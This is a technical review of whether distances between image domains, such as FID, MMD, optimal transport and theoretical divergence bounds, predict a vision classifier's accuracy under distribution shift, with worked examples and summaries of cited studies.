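# Does visual similarity between domains predict how well a model generalises?

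## The question, and how distance between sets of images is measured

A vision model is a program that learns from example images to do a task, such as naming the object in a picture. People often train a model on one kind of image and then use it on another. A hospital may buy a tumour detector trained on another hospital's scans, or a company may train a warehouse robot on computer-generated scenes and then use it in a real warehouse. People usually expect the model to do better the more alike the two kinds of image look. If this were reliably true, it would be very useful, because a proper test requires labelled images from the new setting, and labels are expensive, whereas most measures of resemblance need only the images. Researchers have tested the expectation with many such measures and found conflicting results, partly because "alike" has several technical meanings and partly because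 they were trying to predict different things.

*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, a standard test of how well a classifier handles a visual style it wasn't trained on. The dataset holds 9,991 images of dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. An experimenter trains a classifier on three styles, such as paintings, cartoons and sketches, and tests it on the one left out, in this case photographs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports that classifiers with ordinary training were correct on 97.8% of photographs when photographs were left out, and on 79.1% of sketches when sketches were.

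Although the three training styles include no photographs, the network has usually been pretrained on them, so the photograph result does not necessarily show that it overcame a visual difference. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, for example, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained on PACS in the same way, starting with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. Anyone measuring the distance between the training and test images therefore has to decide whether to include the pretraining images.

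A domain is a source of images with its own distribution, such as photographs, sketches or one hospital's scans. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz formally treat a domain as a probability distribution over image-label pairs, and a dataset as a sample from it. The source is the domain a model learned from, and the target is the new domain it is tested on. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on a target that differs from the training data. The accuracy gap is accuracy on held-out source data minus accuracy on the target.

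Target accuracy is easily confused with the gap between source and target accuracy, and confusing them can reverse a conclusion. The ordinarily trained PACS models of Alhamoud and colleagues scored 94.69% on held-out source images and 80.24% on the target, a gap of 14.45 points. On VLCS, a benchmark that combines four collections of photographs, the same training method gave 84.34% and 74.55%, a gap of 9.79 points. Li and colleagues had earlier compared the average neural network features of each domain in the two benchmarks, and found the PACS domains clearly further apart. The larger gap on PACS could therefore be cited as evidence that visual distance hurts generalisation, and its higher target accuracy as evidence against.

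### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose five clinics want to use a company's skin-lesion model, and the company wants to know at which clinic it will do worst. The model and source are fixed and only the target varies, so a useful distance has to rank the five targets by how well the model will do on them. The leave-one-out tests on PACS are similar, but in them the source changes along with the target. The model tested on photographs is trained on paintings, cartoons and sketches, while the model tested on sketches is trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons.

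Sometimes the target is fixed and the choice is which dataset to train on. Closeness to the target still seems a sensible guide, but the other qualities that make training data good also matter. In object detection, where a model must find and label every object in a scene, *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) argues that a single overall distance between image sets does not account for the number of objects in each picture, their sizes or the mix of classes. If so, it is the wrong tool for ranking synthetic training sets, even if it fairly summarises how the pictures look.

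A developer who wants to rank fifty models on one known shift can't do so with a distance computed on the features of an outside network, even one that orders targets well. The source and target stay the same, so the distance is identical for all fifty models. The ranking has to use some property of the models themselves. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz discuss the simplest candidate, accuracy on held-out source images, and point out that choosing by it assumes that training and test examples follow similar distributions, which is what is in doubt.

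Predicting which individual images a model will get wrong, for example to send them to a human, requires a score for each image rather than a single distance between two datasets. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) scored each test image by its similarity to its closest match in a pretraining collection of 400 million pictures. This score was only weakly related to whether a fine-tuned model answered correctly.

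A metric can do well on one of these tasks and be useless for another, so the claim that distance predicts generalisation means little unless we know which task the metric was tested on.

### Comparing one picture with another

The oldest measures compare images pixel by pixel. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels of two images. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses MSE on a logarithmic scale, as 10·log₁₀(L²/MSE) decibels, where L is the largest possible pixel value, 255 for an 8-bit image. An MSE of 210 corresponds to about 24.9 decibels. Each can be calculated from the other, so PSNR adds no information to MSE.

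Neither distinguishes one kind of damage from another. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, altered a photograph of a boat in five ways and tuned each alteration so that the MSE came to 210. The five results differ drastically in quality to a human eye. Their alternative, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows of the two images in brightness, contrast and pattern:

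SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the mean intensity in a window, σ² the variance, σₓᵧ the covariance between the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the ratio stable when a denominator is near zero. Identical windows score 1. The boats' average score over the whole picture was 0.99 for a shift in brightness, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for salt-and-pepper noise, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for heavy JPEG compression. This order matches what people see much better than five equal values do.

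A more basic limitation for questions about generalisation, though, is that all three measures require aligned images. A given pixel in a sketch of one dog has no counterpart in a photograph of another dog. Pixel measures therefore suit synthetic shifts, where software alters a photograph and the original is still available. They are very badly suited to natural shifts, which arise from how people collected the images. Pixel distances can still be averaged over unrelated pairs, but the result is hard to interpret. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of white dogs and black dogs, which a per-pixel comparison puts far apart although both are dogs.

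LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) moves the comparison from pixels to the internal activations of a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, pass both images through the network and collect the activations at several layers. At each position they scale the activation vector to unit length, weight its channels and take the squared difference between the two images. They then average over positions and add up the layers:

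d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ − ŷ₀ₗ)‖²

The ŷ are the scaled activations of the two images at layer l, and Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of that layer. The inner sum runs over the layer's positions, and wₗ holds the channel weights, which can be left at 1 or fitted to human judgments.

To test whether this matches human perception, Zhang and colleagues showed people a small patch of an image with two distorted versions of it and asked which was closer to the original. People agreed with the pooled human answers 73.9% of the time, which is the practical ceiling, while guessing would give 50%. Three ordinary classification networks, not tuned to human judgments, scored between 67.0% and 68.9%. Plain pixel distance and SSIM both scored about 63%. Blur is a standard example of how pixel distance differs from perception, because it changes pixel values little but people notice it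 at once.

The patches were only 64 pixels square, to keep the judgments on low-level appearance rather than meaning. High agreement on such patches therefore does not make LPIPS a measure of whether two pictures show the same sort of thing. Zhang and colleagues also ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, which no refinement of the formula can settle. A viewer can defend either answer. A classifier of shapes would have to treat the two circles as more alike, and a classifier of colours the two red shapes, so there may be no single visual similarity that is right for every task.

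### Comparing two collections of pictures

Photographs and sketches usually aren't paired one to one, so comparing a set of each requires a distance between distributions. Most current methods first use a neural network to turn each image into an embedding, a vector of numbers (also called features) that represents the image. They then compare the two sets of vectors.

The Fréchet distance, in the form that image researchers use, reduces each cloud to its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how far they vary together. The squared distance is

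‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is this formula on the 2,048 features of Inception-v3, a network that learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Despite the name, an FID value is the squared distance.

For example, two one-dimensional Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with means 0 and 1 and standard deviations 1 and 2 have a squared Fréchet distance of 2. The means contribute (0 − 1)² = 1. The variances are 1 and 4, so the spreads contribute 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1, which is the same as (1 − 2)². Two Gaussians with equal spread and means √2 apart also have a squared distance of 2, so the distance alone doesn't show whether the images changed in kind or became more varied. *CADMA* (2026) similarly criticises the use of FID to evaluate image generators, because a better score can come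 from more faithful images, more diverse ones, or both.

The formula also misses any difference that doesn't change the mean or covariance. For example, a distribution with half its mass at −1 and half at +1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its distance from the standard bell curve is zero, even though the two have very different shapes.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can pick up differences of that sort. It rests on a kernel k, a function of two points whose value is high when the points are similar. One takes the average kernel value over pairs within the first set, adds the average over pairs within the second, and subtracts twice the average over mixed pairs:

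MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

If both sets come from the same distribution, mixed pairs are as similar as unmixed ones and the result is zero. For some kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), the population value is zero only in that case. The user must choose the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth σ, which determines how close two points must be to count as similar. For the two bell curves above, MMD² is about 0.16 with a bandwidth of 1 and about 0.01 with a bandwidth of 10. Bischoff and colleagues explain that MMD² shrinks towards zero when the bandwidth is very small or very large, and that a common rule of thumb is to use the median distance between points. Two MMD values are comparable only if they were computed with the same kernel and the same features.

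Another approach trains a classifier to tell source images from target images and records its error rate ε on held-out images. The proxy A-distance is 2(1 − 2ε). It is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing (ε = 0.5) and 2 when the classifier makes no errors. The measure is respected largely because it approximates a quantity in a theoretical bound on target error. Its value depends on the classifier as well as the data. For the two bell curves, the best possible rule errs on about 30.5% of points, which gives a distance of 0.78, while the best rule with a single cut-off errs on about 32.7%, which gives 0.69.

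Bischoff and colleagues examined the closely related classifier two-sample test, which reports the classifier's accuracy directly, and found that this accuracy can be too low or too high. On two distributions for which the best achievable accuracy is 0.65, a network with too few samples or too few hidden units scored about 0.5, as it would for identical distributions. In high dimensions, the accuracy can be too high. They fitted a crude model and a visibly better one to handwritten digits, and the classifier distinguished each from the real digits with an accuracy of 1.0.

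That ceiling is the more serious problem for domains that differ in style. A good network should easily separate sketches from photographs, and cartoons from photographs. If so, both pairs score close to 2, and the measure can't be used to tell whether sketches or cartoons are further from photographs. The classifier may also be relying on something irrelevant to the task, such as the text in the corner of an X-ray.

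Optimal transport measures the distance between two distributions as the least work needed to turn one into the other, like moving a pile of earth into a new shape. For two samples of equal size, this means pairing each source image with exactly one target image so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible. If distances are squared, the best plan for the two bell curves sends each point x to 1 + 2x, so each point moves by 1 + x and the average squared move is 1 + 1 = 2. This matches the earlier answer because the Fréchet formula is the squared version of optimal transport for Gaussian distributions. Optimal transport also works for other distributions, so it detects the difference between the two lumps and the bell curve. However, the exact solution takes time proportional to the cube of the number of images, and estimates from samples approach the true value very slowly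 when the embeddings are long.

All these distances, as people ordinarily use them, ignore labels, so they cannot measure a change in the relation between image and label. This matters a great deal under concept shift, where that relation changes, and less under covariate shift, where only the images change. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled seven datasets and single out one, a set of coloured handwritten digits, in which the domain affects how images map to labels. In the others, the domain probably changes only the images.

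Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, bring the labels in. Their optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD) charges the following for moving a labelled image (x, y) to another labelled image (x′, y′):

[d(x, x′)ᵖ + Wₚ(αᵧ, αᵧ′)ᵖ]^(1/p)

The first term is the distance between the two images' features, and the exponent p is usually 1 or 2. In the second term, αᵧ is the set of all images with label y, and Wₚ is the transport distance between two such sets. Two labels are therefore close when their images are close. The definition works even for datasets with no labels in common, such as one of cars and one of dogs.

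If two datasets contain the same four clusters of images at the corners of a square, but one labels them left and right and the other labels them top and bottom, the image-only transport distance between them is zero and the OTDD is not. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi give an example in which including labels in the cost reverses which of two pairs of datasets is closer. However, OTDD represents a label only by its images, so swapping the names "cat" and "dog" throughout a copy of the source leaves the OTDD between them at zero, even though a classifier that was perfect on the source would get every cat and dog in the copy wrong. OTDD also requires labels from the target, and anyone who has plenty of those can measure accuracy directly. It is better suited to choosing a training set for a target with some labelled examples than to predicting failure on an unlabelled one.

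### The network behind the features

Any of these set distances can be computed on any embedding, and the choice of embedding can change the result. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) ran an image generator normally, then with fewer refinement steps to produce worse images. Human raters comparing the images in pairs preferred the full version in 92.5% of comparisons and the shortened one in 6.9%. FID, where lower is better, gave the opposite ranking, with 21.40 for the full version and 18.42 for the shortened one.

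The kernel inception distance (KID), which keeps the Inception features but replaces the Fréchet formula with an MMD, was wrong in the same way. CMMD matched the raters' judgement, at 0.721 against 0.951. It is an MMD on features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. Since KID and CMMD are both MMDs, the features seem to be the main cause of the error, although the two also use different kernels.

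A more recent comparison shows a milder version of the effect. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) compares a new way of sampling images with existing ones in nine settings. The new method scores best in all nine by a Fréchet distance on the features of DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions or labels. By CMMD it scores best in eight, and in the ninth both rivals have lower distances (0.559 and 0.579, against 0.602). The generator in that setting works in a space built on DINOv2 features, so the DINOv2 distance was not a neutral measure there. A similar problem arises when FID is used to explain the accuracy of a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, because the network used to compute FID was trained on the same photographs. That might make the distance more relevant to the classifier's errors, or it might hide differences that both networks fail to represent.

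The problem is worse for images that look little like everyday photographs. *M3-Score* (2026), which examines synthetic radiology images, rates KID as far more reliable than FID at the small sample sizes typical of medicine. But it notes that KID still uses Inception features, which are poorly matched to medical images, and that CLIP was also trained on natural images. Bischoff and colleagues compared chest X-rays using a version of CLIP fine-tuned on X-rays, instead of Inception or standard CLIP.

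### Known faults of FID

FID remains the default measure, so many of the studies that compare visual similarity with accuracy depend on it. It assumes that image features follow a Gaussian distribution, which is false for ordinary image sets. Jayasumana and colleagues applied three statistical tests to the Inception features of 30,000 everyday photographs, and all three rejected a Gaussian distribution with very high confidence. CLIP features failed the tests too, so a Fréchet distance computed on them would have the same problem. The researchers also built an artificial example in which four clusters of data move steadily apart while the overall mean and covariance stay the same. The Fréchet distance from the starting distribution stayed at zero, while the MMD rose at every step.

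A more practical concern is that FID needs many images. It uses the covariance matrix of 2,048 features, which has about four million entries and is hard to estimate from small samples. In one test on a widely used generator, Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 images for a reliable FID. PACS has 9,991 images in four styles, or about 2,500 per style. At such sizes FID is also biased, by an amount that depends on the sample size and on the images, so comparisons between domains of unequal size are risky. An existing correction for the bias did not fix the ranking in the experiment with human raters.

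Some damage even improves the FID score. When Jayasumana and colleagues replaced a random fifth of the codes from which a decoder rebuilds each picture, the pictures became visibly worse, but FID fell from 21.40 to 18.02. CMMD correctly rose, from 0.721 to 1.190. Careless resizing and compression also alter the features and hence the score, according to work by Parmar, Zhang and Zhu cited in *TRIG* (2026). If two domains have images at different resolutions, part of the measured distance between them may come from resizing.

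Bischoff and colleagues found a failure of FID that is more relevant to domains, using real photographs. They split ImageNet into dogs and everything else. FID gave a larger distance between two sets of non-dog images than between a set of dog images and a set of non-dog images. The other distances they tried, on the same Inception features, ranked the two pairs correctly, so the error in this case came from the Fréchet formula or its estimation, not from the network alone.

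Most of this criticism comes from people who judge image generators, usually by what human viewers prefer. Predicting a classifier's accuracy is a different standard, so CMMD's agreement with human raters and FID's disagreement with them don't show whether either metric predicts accuracy. Alhamoud and colleagues did, however, report that FID between source and target was a poor guide to how well their models generalised.

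### Correlation and error

Studies use several statistics to measure how closely distance and accuracy are related across source–target pairs. Pearson r, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman ρ is the same calculation on ranks, so it reaches 1 or −1 whenever accuracy always rises or always falls with distance, even if the points don't form a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that a fitted prediction accounts for. For a straight line fitted to the same points, it equals r², so an r of 0.7 accounts for about half the variation. Mean absolute error is the average size of the prediction error, in percentage points when the prediction is an accuracy. A good distance measure correlates negatively with accuracy and positively with the accuracy gap.

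A forecast can correlate perfectly with the actual results and still have a large error. If it is always 15 points too high, r and ρ are exactly 1, but the mean absolute error is 15 points. Such a forecast would be useful for choosing between clinics but unreliable for deciding whether the model is safe to use at any of them.

Correlations over a few domains are also fragile. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's first results, the PACS styles from easiest to hardest were photographs, paintings, sketches (79.1%) and cartoons (78.0%). In their 2021 figures, reprinted in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026), cartoons (80.8%) are easier than sketches (79.3%), although the images are the same. With four domains, one such swap lowers a perfect ρ of 1 to 0.8.

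## What theory says a distance can guarantee

Since correlations over a few domains are so fragile, it would be useful to have a theorem that connects distance to accuracy. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known one. It covers classifiers that choose between two classes:

target error ≤ source error + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Both errors are for the same classifier. The other terms depend on H, the set of classifiers under consideration, such as all those that divide a feature space with a straight line.

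The distance d depends on how often classifiers in H disagree with one another. Take any two of them, h and h′, and find the share of source images on which they give different labels, then the share of target images. The distance is twice the largest difference between these shares that any pair produces:

d(S, T) = 2 max |Prₛ(h ≠ h′) − Prₜ(h ≠ h′)|

The distance d ranges from 0 to 2, and computing it requires no labels. A difference between the domains that no classifier in H can detect adds nothing to d.

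λ is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H reaches. When it is large, no classifier in H does well on both domains, so there is little reason to expect one trained on the source to do well on the target.

To prove the bound, let h* be a classifier whose source and target errors add up to λ. Whenever h mislabels a target image, either h* mislabels it too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. They can disagree on a source image only if at least one of them mislabels it, so that source rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities shows that the target error of h is at most its source error plus ½d plus λ.

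In practice d has to be estimated from samples, so the full theorem includes a further term for sampling error. Ben-David and colleagues later experiment with product reviews, using linear classifiers on 1,600 word features and up to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. In that setting the extra term is about 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. They say they have far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers, and they use it only as a guide to what matters.

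The proxy A-distance estimates d, the distance in the bound, but it is never larger than d and is even smaller if its classifier is imperfectly trained. A guarantee requires a value at least as large as d, so putting the proxy into the bound doesn't give a guarantee.

Estimating λ is harder because it includes the error on the target, which can't be measured without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ well would not need to adapt a source classifier. For the product reviews, they treat λ as negligible because words of praise mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. Under those conditions, as people hope, more distant product types made worse training data for a classifier of clothing reviews.

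### A toy case

Suppose an image has only two features, x and brightness. In the source, class 0 has x = −1 and class 1 has x = +1, the classes are equally common, and every image has the same brightness. The classifier predicts class 1 whenever x is above 0, regardless of brightness, so it is always right on the source. Let H contain every classifier that predicts class 1 when x is above a fixed threshold and class 0 otherwise. The table gives the results for four targets, with the optimal transport distance computed on the inputs alone.

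| Target | Transport distance | ½ d | λ | Accuracy the bound guarantees | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness raised by 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Labels swapped | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Both classes moved by +1.5 along x | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Each class moved 1.5 away from the threshold | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The largest distance causes no loss of accuracy, because the images move parallel to the decision boundary. A move of +1.5 along x takes class 0 across the threshold, to 0.5, and halves the accuracy. When the classes move apart, to −2.5 and 2.5, the transport distance is again 1.5, but the classifier makes no mistakes. The effect on accuracy depends on the direction of the movement relative to the boundary, which an ordinary distance between image sets does not measure.

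Swapping the labels is an extreme concept shift. The images stay the same, so every distance computed on inputs alone is zero, and better features would not help.

The bound does better than the transport distance on the first three targets and gives their accuracy exactly. It ignores brightness, which no classifier in H uses, and λ accounts for the swapped labels, though we could compute it only because we knew the target labels. When the classes move apart, the bound guarantees nothing, yet the classifier is perfect. An upper bound only limits how high the error can go, so it can rank targets in the wrong order and still hold, as it does here for the two targets at distance 1.5. Distance and error would correlate only if the error rose and fell roughly with the bound, which the proof doesn't guarantee.

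The result also depends on H. If we expand H to include classifiers that use brightness, one of them can separate the brightened target from the source, so ½d rises from 0 to 1. The guarantee then falls from 100% to 0%, even though the images and the classifier in use haven't changed. A neural network can respond to brightness and many other features, so for flexible models the distance term is likely to be large whether or not the shift reduces accuracy.

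A target farther from the source can be easier to label than a nearer one, even for a learner that makes the best use of the available information. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) gives an example in which points lie on a circle and a line through the centre divides them into two classes. The source fills one quarter of the circle, and the opposite quarter is farther from it in optimal transport distance than an adjacent quarter is. Each point in the opposite quarter lies directly across the centre from a source point and always belongs to the other class, so the source labels determine all the labels there. They determine the labels in an adjacent quarter only some of the time, and even the best possible learner gets 12.5% of that quarter wrong on average.

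Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021), tested the bound on about 12,000 networks trained on PACS, VLCS and rotated handwritten digits. They computed the distance on each network's own features, so its value differed between networks, and measured how well the bound ranked the networks by target error. With λ calculated from the target labels, one version of the bound reached an average Spearman ρ of 0.496. Without λ, it reached 0.136. Source error alone reached 0.712, so adding the distance made the ranking worse. The same distance alone reached 0.057, according to the paper's appendix.

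This happened because, much as in the toy case, the networks' features usually allowed a single classifier to do well on both domains, so λ was small, but also made the domains easy to tell apart, so the distance was large. Forcing the domains to look alike is not a safe remedy, because doing so raised λ in work that Vedantam and colleagues cite. Their experiment is about ranking models on a given shift, so it doesn't show whether a distance can rank several targets for one model.

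### When the labels keep their meaning

A small distance does not guarantee low target error, even under covariate shift, where no image changes its label. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with an example in which source and target points alternate along a line. Every source point is in class 0 and every target point is in class 1. No point has two labels, so covariate shift holds. With 1,000 points in each domain, the share of source points in any interval differs from the share of target points by at most 0.001, so ½d is 0.001 for classifiers that cut the line once. Any such classifier that labels every source point correctly is wrong on at least 99.9% of the target points.

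No algorithm can fix this, because the learner would have received the same labelled source points and unlabelled target points if the target points had all belonged to class 0. Whatever it predicts, its error rates under the two possible labellings add to 100%, so it is wrong on at least half the target points under one of them. They also prove that a small λ is not enough without a small distance, even under covariate shift, so a guarantee requires both.

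Similar images usually have the same label, which is why a small distance on good features can be informative in practice. But covariate shift does not imply that similar images share a label, so this has to be assumed separately. Covariate shift only requires that an identical image be labelled the same way in both domains. Two large collections of photographs rarely contain the same image, so almost any labelling of the two is consistent with covariate shift.

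Giving more weight to source images that resemble the target shrinks the distance, but it can also increase the target error. In one of their examples, source points fill the line from 0 to 1, target points occupy a short stretch at the top end, and every available classifier predicts class 1 below its cut-off and class 0 above it. The source points in the top stretch belong to class 1, but those in a wider stretch just below belong to class 0. Ordinary training predicts class 0 in the top stretch, because getting the wider stretch wrong would cause more errors. Reweighting makes the top stretch count for more, which changes the prediction there to class 1. This cuts the target error from 100% to almost nothing if the target labels match the source labels in that stretch, but raises it from almost nothing to 100% if they are the opposite. The unlabelled target data are the same in both cases,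 so they can't be used to tell whether reweighting will help.

### Transfer in one direction

A model can generalise well in one direction and badly in the other, even though the transport distance is the same both ways. In the earlier toy example, the source classes sit at −1 and 1 and the target classes at −2.5 and 2.5, a distance of 1.5. Any cut-off that separates the source classes also separates the target classes. But a model trained on the target classes could use a cut-off at 2, which fits them perfectly and gets half of the source domain wrong.

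FID, MMD, the proxy A-distance and d are also symmetric. A forecast based on only one of them predicts the same accuracy in both directions of transfer, so if the accuracies differ, it is wrong for at least one direction. Experiments with photograph collections and with scans from different hospitals find such differences in accuracy. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) raises the same objection to the divergences theorists commonly use.

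*On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple geometric example. One domain fills a square, with class 1 in the right half. The other is a horizontal line across the middle of the square. A straight cut that classifies the whole square correctly also classifies the line correctly. But any slanted cut through the line's midpoint can classify the line perfectly, and a diagonal one gets a quarter of the square wrong. With images, the comparable case would be training under every kind of lighting and testing under one, or the reverse.

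Their remedy is to compute the distance using only classifiers with low source error, and to count only disagreements that are more common on the target. This localised distance is 0 from square to line and 1 from line to square, whereas the original d is the same in both directions.

A source can also contain too few examples near the cut-off between two labels. Suppose the true cut-off is 0 and a learner places it at t. If target points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the learner mislabels a share t of them. If source points thin out towards the cut-off, so that only a share t² lies between 0 and t, the learner mislabels only that share. A source error of 1% then means that t is 0.1 and the target error is 10%. If the source and target are swapped, a source error of 1% means a target error of 0.01%.

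Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, use examples of this kind to argue that no symmetric distance can describe transfer. They propose a transfer exponent ρ, the smallest number for which some constant C makes the following true of every classifier in H:

C × (excess source error) ≥ (excess target error)^ρ

Excess error is error above the best that any classifier in H achieves. In the example, ρ is 2 when the source is the thinned-out domain and the target is the even one, and ½ when they are swapped. If the labels have no noise, target error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ρ) as the number n of source examples grows. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many examples when ρ is 2, 10 times when it is 1, and about 3 times when it is ½.

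When the exponent is below 1, source examples are more useful than target examples. This happens when the source has more points close to the boundary or cleaner labels. Laboratory data may have either advantage over data from everyday use. So the best training set for a target is not always the one that looks most like it.

An asymmetric measure can still be a poor one. Density ratios and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard asymmetric comparison of two distributions, can become infinite if the target contains anything the source lacks, even something irrelevant to the classifier. Dong and colleagues found a similar fault in a version of the transfer exponent. It is infinite for two sources, even though the best learner's target error is about four times as high with one source as with the other.

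### Estimating accuracy without target labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even estimating accuracy, a more modest aim than the bound's guarantee, is also impossible by any method without assumptions about the shift or the classifier. This holds even for someone who knows the labelled source distribution and the unlabelled target distribution perfectly. That person can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if this knowledge and the assumptions together determine how likely each label is for each target image. If two different answers remain possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other, and the data cannot show which is true. Because these label probabilities also identify the best classifier, estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as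 hard as finding the best one.

Either of two common assumptions lets one estimate a classifier's error on the target without target labels. The first is covariate shift, provided the source includes every kind of image found in the target. One can then weight the classifier's source errors by how common each kind of image is in the target relative to the source. The second is label shift, where the mix of classes changes but the images within each class do not. The weights are then the ratios of target to source class frequencies, which one can recover using the unlabelled target images.

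The two assumptions can give different answers from the same data. Suppose half the patients at one hospital have a disease, and a spot appears on 90% of scans from ill patients and 30% of scans from healthy ones. A classifier that predicts disease whenever the spot appears is right 80% of the time. At a second hospital, the spot appears on only 36% of scans, compared with 60% at the first.

Under covariate shift, the probability of illness with or without a spot is the same at both hospitals. At the first, 75% of patients with a spot were ill, and 12.5% of those without one. With a spot rate of 36% at the second hospital, the error there is 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.125 = 0.17, so accuracy rises from 80% to 83%. Under label shift, the second hospital has fewer ill patients, but spots are as common among the ill and among the healthy as before. The same 36% spot rate then implies that 10% of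 its patients are ill. The classifier still misses 10% of ill patients and wrongly flags 30% of healthy ones, so the error is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.28 and accuracy falls to 72%. Any distance between the two hospitals' scans has the same value in both cases, so it cannot show whether accuracy rose or fell. Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves.

Knowing how the images were produced can sometimes settle which assumption to make. If the second hospital screens healthy people, label shift is more plausible. For a classifier trained on photographs and tested on sketches, neither assumption seems plausible, since the source may contain no sketches and a sketched dog does not look like a photographed one. Estimators that use a model's own confidence, including one that Garg and colleagues propose, also depend on assumptions about the shift, even when these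 are unstated.

### What shift multiaccuracy adds

In later versions of the classical bound, the distance depends on the trained classifier h and compares it with every other classifier f in H. If h has nearly the lowest source error that H allows, its target error is at most that lowest source error, plus the distance, plus λ. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) shows that a different training method removes the source-error term.

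The method relies on a quantity called the shift multiaccuracy error:

max over f in H of [Prₜ(h ≠ f) − Prₛ(y ≠ f)]

Here y is the true label. If the value is close to zero, then for every f, h disagrees with f on target images hardly more often than f is wrong on source images. The calculation uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data, which a developer normally has.

To see why this limits target error, let f be the classifier that reaches λ. Whenever h is wrong on a target image, either f is also wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most the source error of f plus the shift multiaccuracy error. Since the source and target errors of f sum to λ, the target error of h is at most λ plus the shift multiaccuracy error. The shift multiaccuracy error is at most the distance plus a quantity that known algorithms can make very small using source data alone, although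 the classifier they produce may have to choose some labels at random.

When source and target are identical and the best classifier in H is wrong on 10% of images, the distance is 0 and λ is 20%, because λ adds the classifier's error on source and target. The older bound then limits target error to 30%, and the new one limits it to 20%.

Stavropoulos also applies the idea to learners that may refuse to return a classifier when they detect a shift. Such a learner must accept if the two input distributions are identical, and if it accepts, its shift multiaccuracy error must be small. This is a practical way to use a distance as a check before deployment, but the check can be slow. For linear classifiers on Gaussian training data with many features, Stavropoulos proves that a broad family of algorithms needs running time that grows as the number of features raised to a power of order 1/ε, where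 ε is the allowed error.

The new bound still contains λ, which nobody can observe without target labels and which no method can avoid in the worst case. In the toy example with swapped labels, the classifier has zero shift multiaccuracy error but gets every target image wrong.

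## One classifier tested on altered and naturally shifted images

No distance between domains can guarantee accuracy without further assumptions, but a distance could still predict it most of the time. To check this directly, researchers train a single classifier, test it on many labelled datasets and see whether it does worse on those further from its training data. They ran most of these experiments between 2020 and 2023, on networks that are small by today's standards. Some concluded that distance predicts accuracy very well and others that it is unreliable. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they obtained the shifted images.

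### AutoEval

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, tried to predict a classifier's accuracy on an unlabelled dataset, a task they named automatic model evaluation, or AutoEval. To learn how accuracy varies with the distance between datasets, they needed many shifted datasets on which they knew the classifier's accuracy. Few real ones existed, so they made their own.

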